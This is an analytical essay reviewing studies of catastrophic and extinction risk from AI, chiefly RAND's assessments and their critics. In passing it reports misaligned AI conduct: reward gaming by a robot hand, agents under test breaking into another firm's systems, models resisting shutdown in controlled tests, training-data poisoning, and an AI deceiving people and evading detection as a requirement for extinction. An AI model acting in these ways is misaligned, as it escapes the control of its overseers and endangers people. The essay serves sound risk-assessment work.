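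Escalation between conventional forces would also fall short of most definitions of a global catastrophe. Garcia considers AI in nuclear command and control the gravest danger. It could cause more false alarms and open new routes for cyberattack. It could also weaken a state's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike, which is what deters an enemy from attempting one.

Willis and colleagues, in RAND's assessment for the US government, distinguish more carefully between the ways AI could cause a nuclear catastrophe. The simplest, which they consider the least likely, is that a badly designed system in nuclear command causes an unintended detonation. They think AI is much more likely to contribute to a mistaken human decision. In their example, a decision-support system wrongly reports an enemy strike, because of a design fault or because an attacker has subverted it, and a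 leader orders retaliation. A leader might also start a war deliberately, trusting too much in technology that seems able to find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces.

A rule that only a human may authorise a launch would prevent the accidental detonation, but not a launch based on the false report, because a human would authorise that one. Time to check the warning would help, as would a source of information that doesn't depend on the same system. Neither would stop the leader who trusts the technology too much. AI could raise the risk even if every state kept it out of nuclear command, for example by helping a military locate a rival's missiles.

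People have worried about combining nuclear weapons with machine intelligence for more than seventy years. *Extinction of the human species* lists military escalation among three proposed pathways from AI to global catastrophe, and the Federation of American Scientists includes nuclear stability among the areas that AI is changing. However, Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on existing dangers, including nuclear war, would lead to global catastrophic risks within their 30-year period. Their scenario describes how a mistaken launch could happen, but they don't estimate its probability.

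Garcia's proposals cover military AI in general and include no separate rule for nuclear command, although she ranks that danger highest. She wants permanent international institutions, measures that build confidence between rivals, more openness about military systems, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes people outside government. She also proposes "responsibility by design", under which developers would build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. The phrase closely matches the title of a 2025 report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, on which she sits.

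Existing agreements are weak. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it is voluntary. UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons proceed by consensus and have produced no binding agreement, partly because states can't agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Moving the talks to the General Assembly would allow decisions by a two-thirds majority, but would risk losing the major military powers. Support for discussion is still broad. In November 2024, 165 states voted for a resolution on military AI and two voted against. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) reports that in 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on the subject and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026.

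### Infrastructure and markets

Software that runs a power grid or a trading desk can do damage without anyone intending a war. In the general pathway, an operator hands control to the software, it fails or an attacker corrupts it, and the damage spreads before people can intervene. To become a global catastrophe, the failure would have to spread to other systems and countries and last long enough to cut off food, water or medical care on a very large scale.

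Willis and colleagues give several examples of the early steps. Operators of power and water systems have begun to use neural networks, a type of AI that learns patterns from data, to detect cyberattacks. An attacker who corrupted the training data could produce a detector that misses real attacks. AI can also forecast electricity demand, and here an attacker might send customers fake discount notices that shift their use to the busiest hours. The resulting blackout could reach hospitals. The control systems are already attractive targets for cyberattack, so the starting point is realistic. The blackout would still be regional unless something spread it further.

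Willis and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 (nearly $600 million in 2024 dollars) because its new high-speed trading software went live with an undetected glitch. They suggest that AI failures could one day cause large losses across the stock market before anyone could correct or reverse them.

Knight Capital is good evidence that automated systems can lose money faster than their owners can respond, but poor evidence that they could cause a global catastrophe. The loss was less than half of the $1 billion at which California's SB 53 begins to count property damage, and Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of $10 trillion is about 23,000 times the loss. More importantly, only one firm lost the money. For the loss to become a catastrophe, other firms would have had to fail in turn, payments and credit would have had to stop, and the shortage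 of money would have had to become a shortage of necessities, and the example illustrates none of those steps. It also concerns automation more than AI, since a fault in any fast trading program could do the same damage, whether or not the program had learned from data.

A more worrying version would involve many firms failing together because they use the same model, or models with the same weakness. Willis and colleagues similarly conclude that the outcome depends on the "weaknesses and connectedness" of the systems, not on revolutionary abilities in the AI. An assessor would therefore need to study how banks, grids and suppliers depend on one another, since testing a single AI model would reveal little about this. Their suggested safeguards include human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to modify or withdraw an AI system after it goes wrong. However, withdrawal is of limited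 use in a case like Knight's, because the money may be gone before anyone acts.

### Human work

Health researchers treat job loss as harmful in itself, while theorists of "gradual disempowerment" treat it as the start of a longer process in which people lose control of their societies.

The main example from health research is *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), published in *BMJ Global Health*. It names three ways in which AI could harm health: control and manipulation of people, lethal autonomous weapons, and effects on work and employment. Its abstract attributes these threats to the misuse of "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and describes human labour as becoming "increasingly obsolescent". Automation can indirectly harm even people who never use an AI system, because work is one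 of the social determinants of health, the conditions of life that affect whether people fall ill.

This is a reasonable argument for counting unemployment in a health assessment, but it doesn't show that unemployment would be a global catastrophe. That would depend on how many people lost their work, for how long, and what support they received. The proposed remedies are mostly political. They are to protect democracy, strengthen public-interest institutions and "dilute power" so that there are effective checks and balances (BMJ Group, 2023). Two of the authors hold senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which may help to explain why the paper discusses weapons and employment together.

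Chin describes how automation could threaten people's survival through the economy. In his model, AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and displaces people from paid jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. He concludes that much of the effort to manage this risk would have to come late in this sequence, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. The step from losing jobs to being unable to afford necessities is uncertain. Under Chin's own remedy, a government would tax the new wealth and pay everyone an income, so people could lose their jobs without going hungry. Job losses would therefore threaten survival only if governments also failed to meet people's needs.

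Gradual disempowerment is a proposed explanation for why that political failure might happen. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) sets out their argument before criticising it. In their scenario, AI systems first become more capable than human experts in many fields, and employers replace workers and managers with them. States have historically needed their citizens' labour and the taxes it yields, which gave governments a reason to listen to citizens. A state that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to listen. Meanwhile, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may make it harder for people to organise. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, until institutions no longer serve human interests.

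On this account, people could lose influence without anyone planning a takeover or any AI system rebelling. Making each system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent this, because a company's AI could serve the company while the company stopped serving people. Extinction could follow because people need land, energy and food, and might eventually lose access to them if they permanently lost influence over how these are used.

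Jedlička objects that the people in this story hardly react. He finds feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. Workers don't strike, voters don't turn against AI, and no serious conflict breaks out. History gives little reason to expect such passivity, and people may act on what they believe AI will do long before it does it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Resistance might stop disempowerment, but Jedlička also expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social disruption.

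A harder objection to the theory concerns ownership and applies even if nobody revolts. If AI systems do what their owners want, people who lose their wages could still own shares, have AI agents invest for them, and vote for taxes on AI companies. The people who run states and companies would have every reason to notice that they were losing control and to correct it. On this view, people would be disempowered only if AI systems disobeyed or a few people took most of the power for themselves. Assessors already list these dangers separately, as loss of control and concentration of power, so gradual disempowerment would add little to the list.

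Defenders reply that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights and tax-funded incomes depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings may not recover if they also have no prospect of work. Formal authority can also survive long after real control is lost. For example, Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he does not decide how the government spends it. Leaders who saw the danger might still hand over decisions, because their company or country would fall behind its rivals if it held back.

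The royal example is weaker than it first appears, because English kings lost their power partly by force and not only by quiet drift. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. The point about competition is stronger, since it explains how people could see the problem and still fail to stop it, though it does not show that they would fail. Pensioners keep their political influence without working, which counts against the theory, but they live in societies that still depend on other people's labour. The theory has not yet been tested in a country where hardly anyone's labour is needed.

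The evidence is strongest for the first step in the process, in which employers replace workers with machines when it pays. The claim that widespread job loss would lead to a permanent loss of political influence rests on arguments about incentives and on partial historical comparisons. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years, but that judgement was mainly about AI systems of superhuman ability and does not settle whether automation could disempower people more gradually. One of their co-authors, Benjamin Boudreaux, described AI at an event hosted by RAND as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that could weaken people's institutions and their control over their own lives.

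### Who counts mass unemployment as a catastrophe

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the clearest case of an assessment that treats unemployment as a potentially catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic harm by examples: more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. According to CFO Dive, the researchers put "inequality and unemployment" among the risks with more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with practical countermeasures.

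That result depends heavily on the financial threshold. If lost wages count as damage, the losses would reach $100 billion if 2 million people each lost a year's pay of $50,000. This would be a serious recession in some countries, but few of the other assessors would call it a global catastrophe. The category also combines unemployment with inequality, so the figure doesn't show what the experts thought about job loss alone.

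Chin treats unemployment as a route to catastrophe, as does *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the conclusions of both depend on what happens after people lose their work. Federspiel and colleagues treat unemployment as a threat to health. Bengio and colleagues include effects on the labour market among systemic risks, which need not be catastrophic. The World Economic Forum includes a lack of jobs in its rankings of global risks, and a risk does not have to threaten civilisation to be included.

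Security-focused assessments usually leave out job loss. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives cyberattacks, misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control as its examples of catastrophic harm. None of the three AI pathways in *Extinction of the human species* involves employment. Garcia discusses machines that take over human roles, but only in war.

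The forecasting tournament instead defines a catastrophe by deaths, so even the loss of every paid job on Earth would count as one only if more than 10% of humanity died within five years. That would depend largely on whether people without wages could still get food and medical care.

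## Can AI risk be assessed without a probability?

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a harm by its size so that they can compare very different dangers on one scale. Willis and colleagues chose not to do this when they assessed AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the Department of Homeland Security. They gave probabilities for some of these hazards but did not rank the six by probability, and they offered no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe.

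### From the literature to four kinds of consequence

The team began by searching academic databases on 11 September 2023 for articles in English from January 2013 onwards, and it also looked for government and policy papers. In Web of Science, a large database, the search matched 251 articles on extreme climate change, 178 on asteroids, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. These counts include duplicates and irrelevant papers, and they don't measure how well scientists understand each hazard. Geologists know a good deal about how supervolcanoes erupt, although that topic had the fewest articles. AI had more than five times as many, but the team found little empirical evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be.

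Six groups of researchers then took one hazard each and answered the same questions. They described what causes the risk, the pathways from cause to harm, the uncertainties, what might change in the next ten years and what people could do about it. They also considered four kinds of consequence:

- mortality, a rough count of deaths within a few years, in steps from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more";
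- ecosystem instability, from slight damage to the destruction of an ecosystem;
- societal instability, meaning economic losses and failures of government;
- reduced human capability, meaning losses in such things as bodily health, relationships with other people and control over one's surroundings.

The last category comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Willis and colleagues deliberately defined it loosely, because a precise definition would have to settle what it means to be human. The category lets the assessment include a worldwide dictatorship that kills few people, which a count of deaths would miss. But the team set no rule for weighing lost capability against lost lives. The four categories can therefore be used to describe how a hazard that would kill more people differs from one that would leave more people powerless, but not to rank the two.

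The team also concentrated on direct effects. This approach suits asteroids better than AI, because the team expects most of the harm from AI to come indirectly, through events such as a war or an epidemic.

### Why the team avoided probabilities

Willis and colleagues did not base the comparison on probabilities, partly because they considered the evidence too sparse. AI is new, the largest eruptions are rare and happened long ago, and extreme climate change depends on processes that scientists understand poorly. Analysts who lack data often turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their judgement. The team thought this would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and would have had low confidence in probabilities for such risks from any source.

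The other reason is that the six hazards come from processes too different to compare on one scale. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but a nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. The team feared that reducing each hazard to a single figure would obscure more information than it conveyed.

This second reason is weaker, because insurers price fires, floods and car crashes in the same currency even though their causes have little in common. Differences in cause matter mainly when some of the probabilities are much more reliable than others, which is again a problem of evidence.

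Instead of probabilities, the team used what some researchers call storylines, which follow an event from cause to consequence and separate the steps that people understand from those they don't. One of its AI examples concerns chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system for discovering drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and it generated new molecules that could be used as weapons. That step has happened, at least in an experiment, but someone would still have to make the molecules, which takes skill and equipment. A government can therefore see that controls on chemical synthesis might help, even if it doesn't know how likely an attack is.

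Willis and colleagues describe AI risk as "deeply uncertain", a term from an earlier book co-written by Robert Lempert, one of the team. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces affect each other, how probable the possibilities are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. The dangers AI might worsen are already hard to quantify. Nobody has a credible probability distribution for a global nuclear war, for example, and AI adds new weapons knowledge, new points of failure and decisions that people can't easily inspect.

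In this part of the assessment, Willis and colleagues use "aleatory" and "epistemic" in unusual senses. "Aleatory" uncertainty usually means chance that remains however much one learns, like the next roll of a fair die, and "epistemic" uncertainty means ignorance that more evidence could reduce, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded. Willis and colleagues instead use "aleatory" for things that research could in principle establish and "epistemic" for things that are both unknown and unknowable, such as the true probability of nuclear war. They add that research can sometimes turn the epistemic kind into the aleatory kind. A reader who takes "epistemic" in its usual sense will therefore think that Willis and colleagues expect more research to settle a question, when they mean that it may be unanswerable.

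### Evidence and geographic reach

Willis and colleagues charted the risks instead of ranking them by probability. The horizontal axis runs from regional consequences on the left to global ones on the right. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, from strong at the bottom to weak at the top.

Two of the entries concern AI, and the paper rates the evidence for both as weak. The first is "unaligned AGI", which the paper treats as a global risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and "unaligned" means that its goals conflict with human ones. The second is "AI's effects on existing risks". How far those effects would reach depends on which risks AI makes worse, since a blackout might stay within one region and a large nuclear war would not.

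The paper's recommendations depend on a hazard's scale and the strength of the evidence about it. For small asteroids and other regional hazards with good evidence, governments can use their ordinary disaster plans. Large asteroids and natural pandemics also have good evidence, but they call for international cooperation. For AI and other hazards with weak evidence, the paper recommends that planners imagine many different futures, run exercises, and choose measures that would work in most of those futures instead of looking for the single best plan.

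Neither axis measures likelihood. Pandemics and large asteroids are both in the bottom right of the chart, although several pandemics have struck since 1918 and an asteroid 3 kilometres wide hits the Earth only about once in 10 million years. The positions of the entries are also based on judgement rather than calculation. The chart is a reasonable guide to what kind of planning a hazard needs, but a poor one to how much to spend on it.

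### What the team found about AI

Willis and colleagues consider AI fundamentally different from the other five hazards because it has no physical force of its own. An asteroid or a virus harms people directly, but software does harm only through the people and machines that act on its output. They therefore treat AI mainly as a risk amplifier. Someone might use it to cause a catastrophe, or it might push an important system in an unintended direction.

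They attribute the unintended cases to several kinds of technical failure. In a specification failure, designers reward a system for something that only resembles what they want. In 2017, for example, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a person judging its success through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward.

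A robustness failure occurs when a system meets conditions its training did not prepare it for. One study tested facial-analysis programs trained on images of mostly lighter-skinned people. The worst program misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women, while all of them misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Attackers can also cause errors by slipping false examples into the training data. In one demonstration, false examples making up 0.1% of the data were enough. Developers may struggle to find such errors, and some early research suggests that retraining a model can hide a fault instead of removing it.

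These experiments are good evidence that the failures occur. None of them shows a failure growing into a global catastrophe, and Willis and colleagues do not estimate how often that would happen.

Their judgement about the trend is inconsistent. One table lists AI risk as increasing over the next decade, but they also write that the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence. Listing the risk as increasing already implies a rough view about its likelihood or severity.

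AI is also the only one of the six hazards for which the assessment lists no way to limit the damage or recover. It considers recovery "not applicable" because the pathways are too poorly defined. That goes further than it needs to, since stored food and working local government would help after many kinds of collapse, whatever the cause. The assessment itself recommends general resilience elsewhere for this reason.

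The team found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years, and it called the likelihood over longer periods, such as a century, unknowable. It also asked what an extremely capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, and described the existing answers as philosophical thought exercises. The support for the 30-year finding is thin. A single footnote cites two works, one about whether AI could be conscious and one arguing that apparent leaps in language models' abilities can result from how researchers measure them. But a system would not have to be conscious to take control, and abilities that improve smoothly can still reach a dangerous level.

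### The probability implied by a budget

A government that spends money on one risk instead of another acts as if it had a rough probability in mind. Suppose it can fund either an asteroid programme or an AI safety programme at the same cost, and that both catastrophes would be equally bad. If it wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible, it should choose the AI programme when

p(AI) × r(AI) > p(asteroid) × r(asteroid)

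where p is the probability of the catastrophe and r is the share of that risk the programme would remove. One large impact in 10 million years gives a probability of about 3 in a million over 30 years. Suppose, with invented figures, that the asteroid programme would remove half of its risk and the AI programme only 1%. The AI programme is then the better choice if the chance of an AI catastrophe in those 30 years is above 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700.

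An official who funds the AI programme on these grounds has accepted that the chance is at least that high, even if nobody writes the number down. But the official doesn't need to know whether it is 1% or 20%, because the decision would be the same. A precise probability matters much more when choosing between programmes on AI and nuclear war, where reasonable estimates could favour either.

Willis and colleagues would avoid the calculation by testing a mix of measures against many scenarios and keeping those that work in most. This is sensible when one measure helps against several hazards. The method still depends partly on likelihood, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to test.

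The team itself makes such judgements when it ranks its nuclear scenarios by likelihood, and when it considers AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". But a few pages earlier it found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on existing dangers would become globally catastrophic within 30 years. Because "high" comes with no number or date, nobody can tell whether the two statements conflict, or check later whether the judgement was right.

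Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give practical reasons for estimating probabilities in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without estimating how likely they are, which makes it hard to prioritise safeguards, set a limit on acceptable risk, or compare policies.

They also explain why reliable probabilities are hard to estimate. The classic model is a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors. Its analysts took a starting fault, such as a loss of coolant, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They then combined the probabilities along each branch to estimate the chance of a disaster. The method assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost any task, especially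 when its wrong answers look like right ones.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when the steps are connected. Suppose a cyberattack has three stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time if the stages are independent, but 50% of the time if a single AI skill decides all three. Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each probability depends on others, and update it when new test results arrive. They still need experts to supply many of the starting probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated ones are hard to obtain.

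One compromise is to estimate a range. In a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors trace pathways from an AI system's abilities to social harm, much as RAND did, but then place the risk in a band and record their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the approach "robust and defensible". RAND's doubts about sparse evidence also apply to bands, but less strongly, because a wide band shows the uncertainty. Even a band from 0.1% to 10% would have settled the choice between the asteroid and AI programmes above.

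### Low confidence and low probability

A lack of evidence is reassuring only if somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found it. Astronomers who search the sky for large asteroids and find none on course for the Earth have good reason to think an impact is unlikely. No comparable search exists for the conditions that would let an AI system take over, so "no compelling evidence" is a much weaker reason to think a takeover is unlikely.

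Willis and colleagues write in a footnote, "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." Their low confidence that something will happen does not imply high confidence that it won't. They mean that they have reported the best current understanding, which could easily change. On that reading, their finding about a takeover is that they knew of nothing in 2024 that should persuade a sceptic, not that they estimated the chance to be small.

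The distinction is easy to lose when other people summarise the work. Two weeks after the assessment was published, Pielke (2024) turned it into a table of "what to fear" in his commentary *Global Existential Risks* and concluded that climate change "is not an existential risk". The RAND team was more cautious in the passage he quotes, writing that any one mechanism of climate change "might not" amount to a global catastrophe or an existential risk, which leaves open whether several together could.

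Another passage Pielke quotes supports him better. In it, the team reports that no published study suggests climate change could kill a quarter of the population in a single event, and that even a century of cumulative losses would fall short of that. Climate scientists have long records and tested models with which to look for such an outcome, so inferring "no risk" from "no evidence" is much safer for climate change than for AI.

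### AI capabilities since 2024

The assessment was already becoming dated when it came out, because its literature search had ended about 13 months before RAND announced the results in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024). The AI chapter mentions some later events, such as Argentina's election in late 2023, but it describes an early generation of language models.

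The premise that existing AI systems are "narrow", each producing output for a single kind of mental task, no longer holds. It was doubtful even in 2024, since the same chapter describes language models that can take on many tasks without specific training. Jackson and colleagues now assume that leading systems are general-purpose and work in open-ended settings.

The chapter also mostly describes AI as a source of information, advice or predictions for a person or another machine to act on. Developers have since built agents that carry out long series of actions on computers, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. AI still has no physical force of its own, but this is less reassuring when it can operate other people's computers.

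Willis and colleagues recorded a dispute over whether rapid progress in AI was a passing phase. Progress remained rapid over the following two years, although that doesn't show how long it will last. They also described takeover scenarios as thought exercises, which needs qualifying because controlled tests in which some models resisted shutdown now provide data on a few of the early steps. Critics dispute how much the tests show.

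The later steps have changed little. No AI system has taken lasting control of anything on a national scale. The American law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so unless someone asks for one sooner, the official comparison of AI with other catastrophic risks could still rest on literature from 2023 in the mid-2030s.

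## Could AI cause human extinction, according to scenario studies?

Willis and colleagues called accounts of an AI takeover thought exercises. Scenario studies try to make those accounts specific enough to check. History offers little help, because extinction from any cause would require events that have been very unlikely in the past or have never happened, as ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species*. Analysts who use scenarios set the odds aside and ask what an AI would have to do to kill everyone, and what would stop it.

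### Working backwards from extinction

The analyst assumes that AI has killed everyone and lists what must have happened first. If a weapon caused the deaths, for example, someone or something must have obtained it, used it on a large enough scale and avoided being stopped. Each step has its own requirements, and the analyst looks for one that nobody could meet, because a single impossible step rules out the whole scenario.

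Chin works in the other direction, from a model's capability forwards to the harm. He found that most warnings about extinction from AI were vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to pose such a threat. Working forwards is a good way to find the harms a particular model might cause, but an analyst can easily stop at the first serious one, which may be far short of extinction. Working backwards from extinction avoids this problem, but analysts can test only the routes they think of, and showing that one route is impossible doesn't rule out the others.

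### RAND's three cases

In May 2025 RAND published a scenario study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". It reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

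The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a collapse of civilisation with survivors did not qualify. It also considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether one would try. One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. The team tested it on three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

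**Nuclear weapons.** The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND study at length, lists three ways the RAND team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, false information might persuade leaders to strike, or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through any of these.

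The main constraint on causing extinction with nuclear weapons is physical. Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number at least 12,000. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A more intelligent AI would face the same limits, but a larger arsenal would change them. According to the news site The Debrief, RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

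**Pathogens.** The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. To cause extinction, an AI would have to manage every step from designing a pathogen to releasing it, and then reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer's article is slightly firmer than the study, calling pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

**Geoengineering** means deliberately altering the climate. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This is the clearest route to extinction in the study, though people might follow it without AI. The team called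 it "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

### The survivors of a 99.99% lethal disease

Suppose a disease infects everyone on Earth and kills 99.99% of them. One person in 10,000 survives, so in a world of 8 billion people the number of survivors is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so 800,000 survivors would be far more than enough. The disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to bring the population below 5,000, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction.

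The calculation also assumes that nobody escapes infection. If 1% escaped, about 81 million people would survive, and only about 800,000 of them would have caught the disease. The team therefore treated isolated communities as the key obstacle to extinction. People who saw a pandemic killing nearly everyone would hide from it, and there would be fewer people to infect as the population fell.

A count of survivors can make their prospects look better than they are. A city of a million would have only about 100 people left, and they might have no working hospitals, power or food supply. According to the study, a much smaller population would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could still follow even if a viable number of people survived the disease. By this arithmetic, such a disease would not directly cause human extinction. That would also require further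 attacks on the survivors or a later disaster that they were too weak to survive.

### What an AI would need

From the three cases, the team drew up four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants, through the computers that run them;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it;
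- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection until it was too late.

Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, "perhaps even unintentionally".

The third requirement arises because the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, includes a stronger version of this point from one speaker, who argues that developers will probably build superintelligent AI before AI that can sustain itself. If such a system brought down civilisation, the speaker argues, it would lose its power supply and stop working, while some people would survive.

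This argument works better for pathogens than for geoengineering. An AI would have to keep running to pursue isolated groups after a pandemic, but long-lived gases would go on heating the planet after every computer had stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for the geoengineering case does not include survival without human maintainers. The claim that an AI would need all four capabilities is therefore too broad, even on the study's own evidence.

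### Too few routes, or a well-chosen limit?

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that Vermeer and his colleagues gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. It said the team had tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI, or a group of people using one, could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. Taking control requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone. The Observatory cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%.

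The comparison supports the claim that conquerors needn't kill most of a population. But it leaves out the Dutch soldiers who died in the days before the surrender, and it relies on an invading army that could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent, such as robots or many human collaborators, and would have to keep control until its plan was complete. RAND's requirements (access to physical systems, persuasion and independence from human maintainers) would therefore still matter, but an AI that already governed the world would not have to act faster than a public health response.

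RAND's team also acknowledged that a capable adversary might realistically combine several methods, so that one reached people who had survived another. This weakens the conclusions about individual cases, because nuclear weapons, for example, could contribute to extinction even if they could not cause it alone.

The effect of combined disasters depends on who survives the first one. If two disasters each killed 99.99% of the people alive at the time, and surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, about 80 people would remain out of 8 billion. In practice, many survivors of a pandemic would live in remote places or have prepared for isolation, which might also protect them from the next disaster. But they would have fewer doctors and engineers and less stored food than before. Assessing combined attacks would require estimating both effects, which the study did not do.

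There is a good case for the study's limits, however. Nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would find some unknown way to kill everyone, because no fact could count against it. The team chose known dangers, so it could compare each one with physical quantities such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland. It could also assume the AI had great advantages, including control of every nuclear weapon, and still reach a conclusion. One reader of the Observatory's reply made a similar point, asking the critics for a concrete example of a strategy the study had missed.

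This defends the study as a test of three routes, but it doesn't support a general conclusion that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Vermeer's statement that "it will be very hard" for AI to kill everyone goes further than three cases allow. The scenarios also don't settle what governments should do. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits, which is a judgement about how much risk those benefits justify. His practical suggestions are less contentious, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics would all reduce the danger, whether it came from an AI or from people.

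### Does extinction have to be deliberate?

Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". Each would require an intention to kill everyone, but that intention could belong to an AI whose developers never meant it to have such a goal. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) disagree that intent is necessary in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They divide omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, into one unintentional kind and four kinds intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI.

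In the unintentional scenario, a form of gradual disempowerment, robots come to dominate work and politics. Growing food becomes less profitable than covering farmland with solar panels for machines. People protest but cannot change the policy. Machines kill some of the protesters, and most of the people still alive eventually starve, though no person or machine sets out to eliminate humanity.

One of Critch and Tsimerman's intentional scenarios also falls outside Vermeer's rule. Governments program drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each attack sets off a larger one, and the drones keep fighting as the populations die. They call this intentional because the states mean to kill some people, much as the law may treat a murderer's unplanned victims as murdered. Vermeer and his colleagues meant an intention to cause extinction, which nobody in this scenario has.

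These are illustrative stories, and Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely they are. They also count outcomes in which "almost all" people die, so the war could leave enough survivors for RAND to call it a catastrophe short of extinction. The starvation story challenges RAND's conclusion more seriously, because the food shortage would last as long as the machines needed the land. But it requires people to fail to protect their food supply over several years, despite plenty of warning. Vermeer's rule is well supported for fast attacks with known weapons, but much less so for slow changes in who controls land and energy.

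### Separating catastrophe from permanent loss

A failure-mode analysis identifies how a system could fail and examines the barriers that should stop each failure from spreading. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this method to AI in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, but that evidence for one step towards it, such as a failure of oversight, doesn't establish the later steps. A complete argument would have to explain why people could neither stop the process nor recover from it.

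They distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In the last of these, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any real influence over the future and any way to get it back. The total probability is

P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E ∩ Cᶜ)

The terms mean the following:

- E is the event that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs, and P(E) is its probability.
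- C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and p_cat is the probability that it happens.
- Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens, so 1 − Q_cat is the probability that at least one of them occurs.
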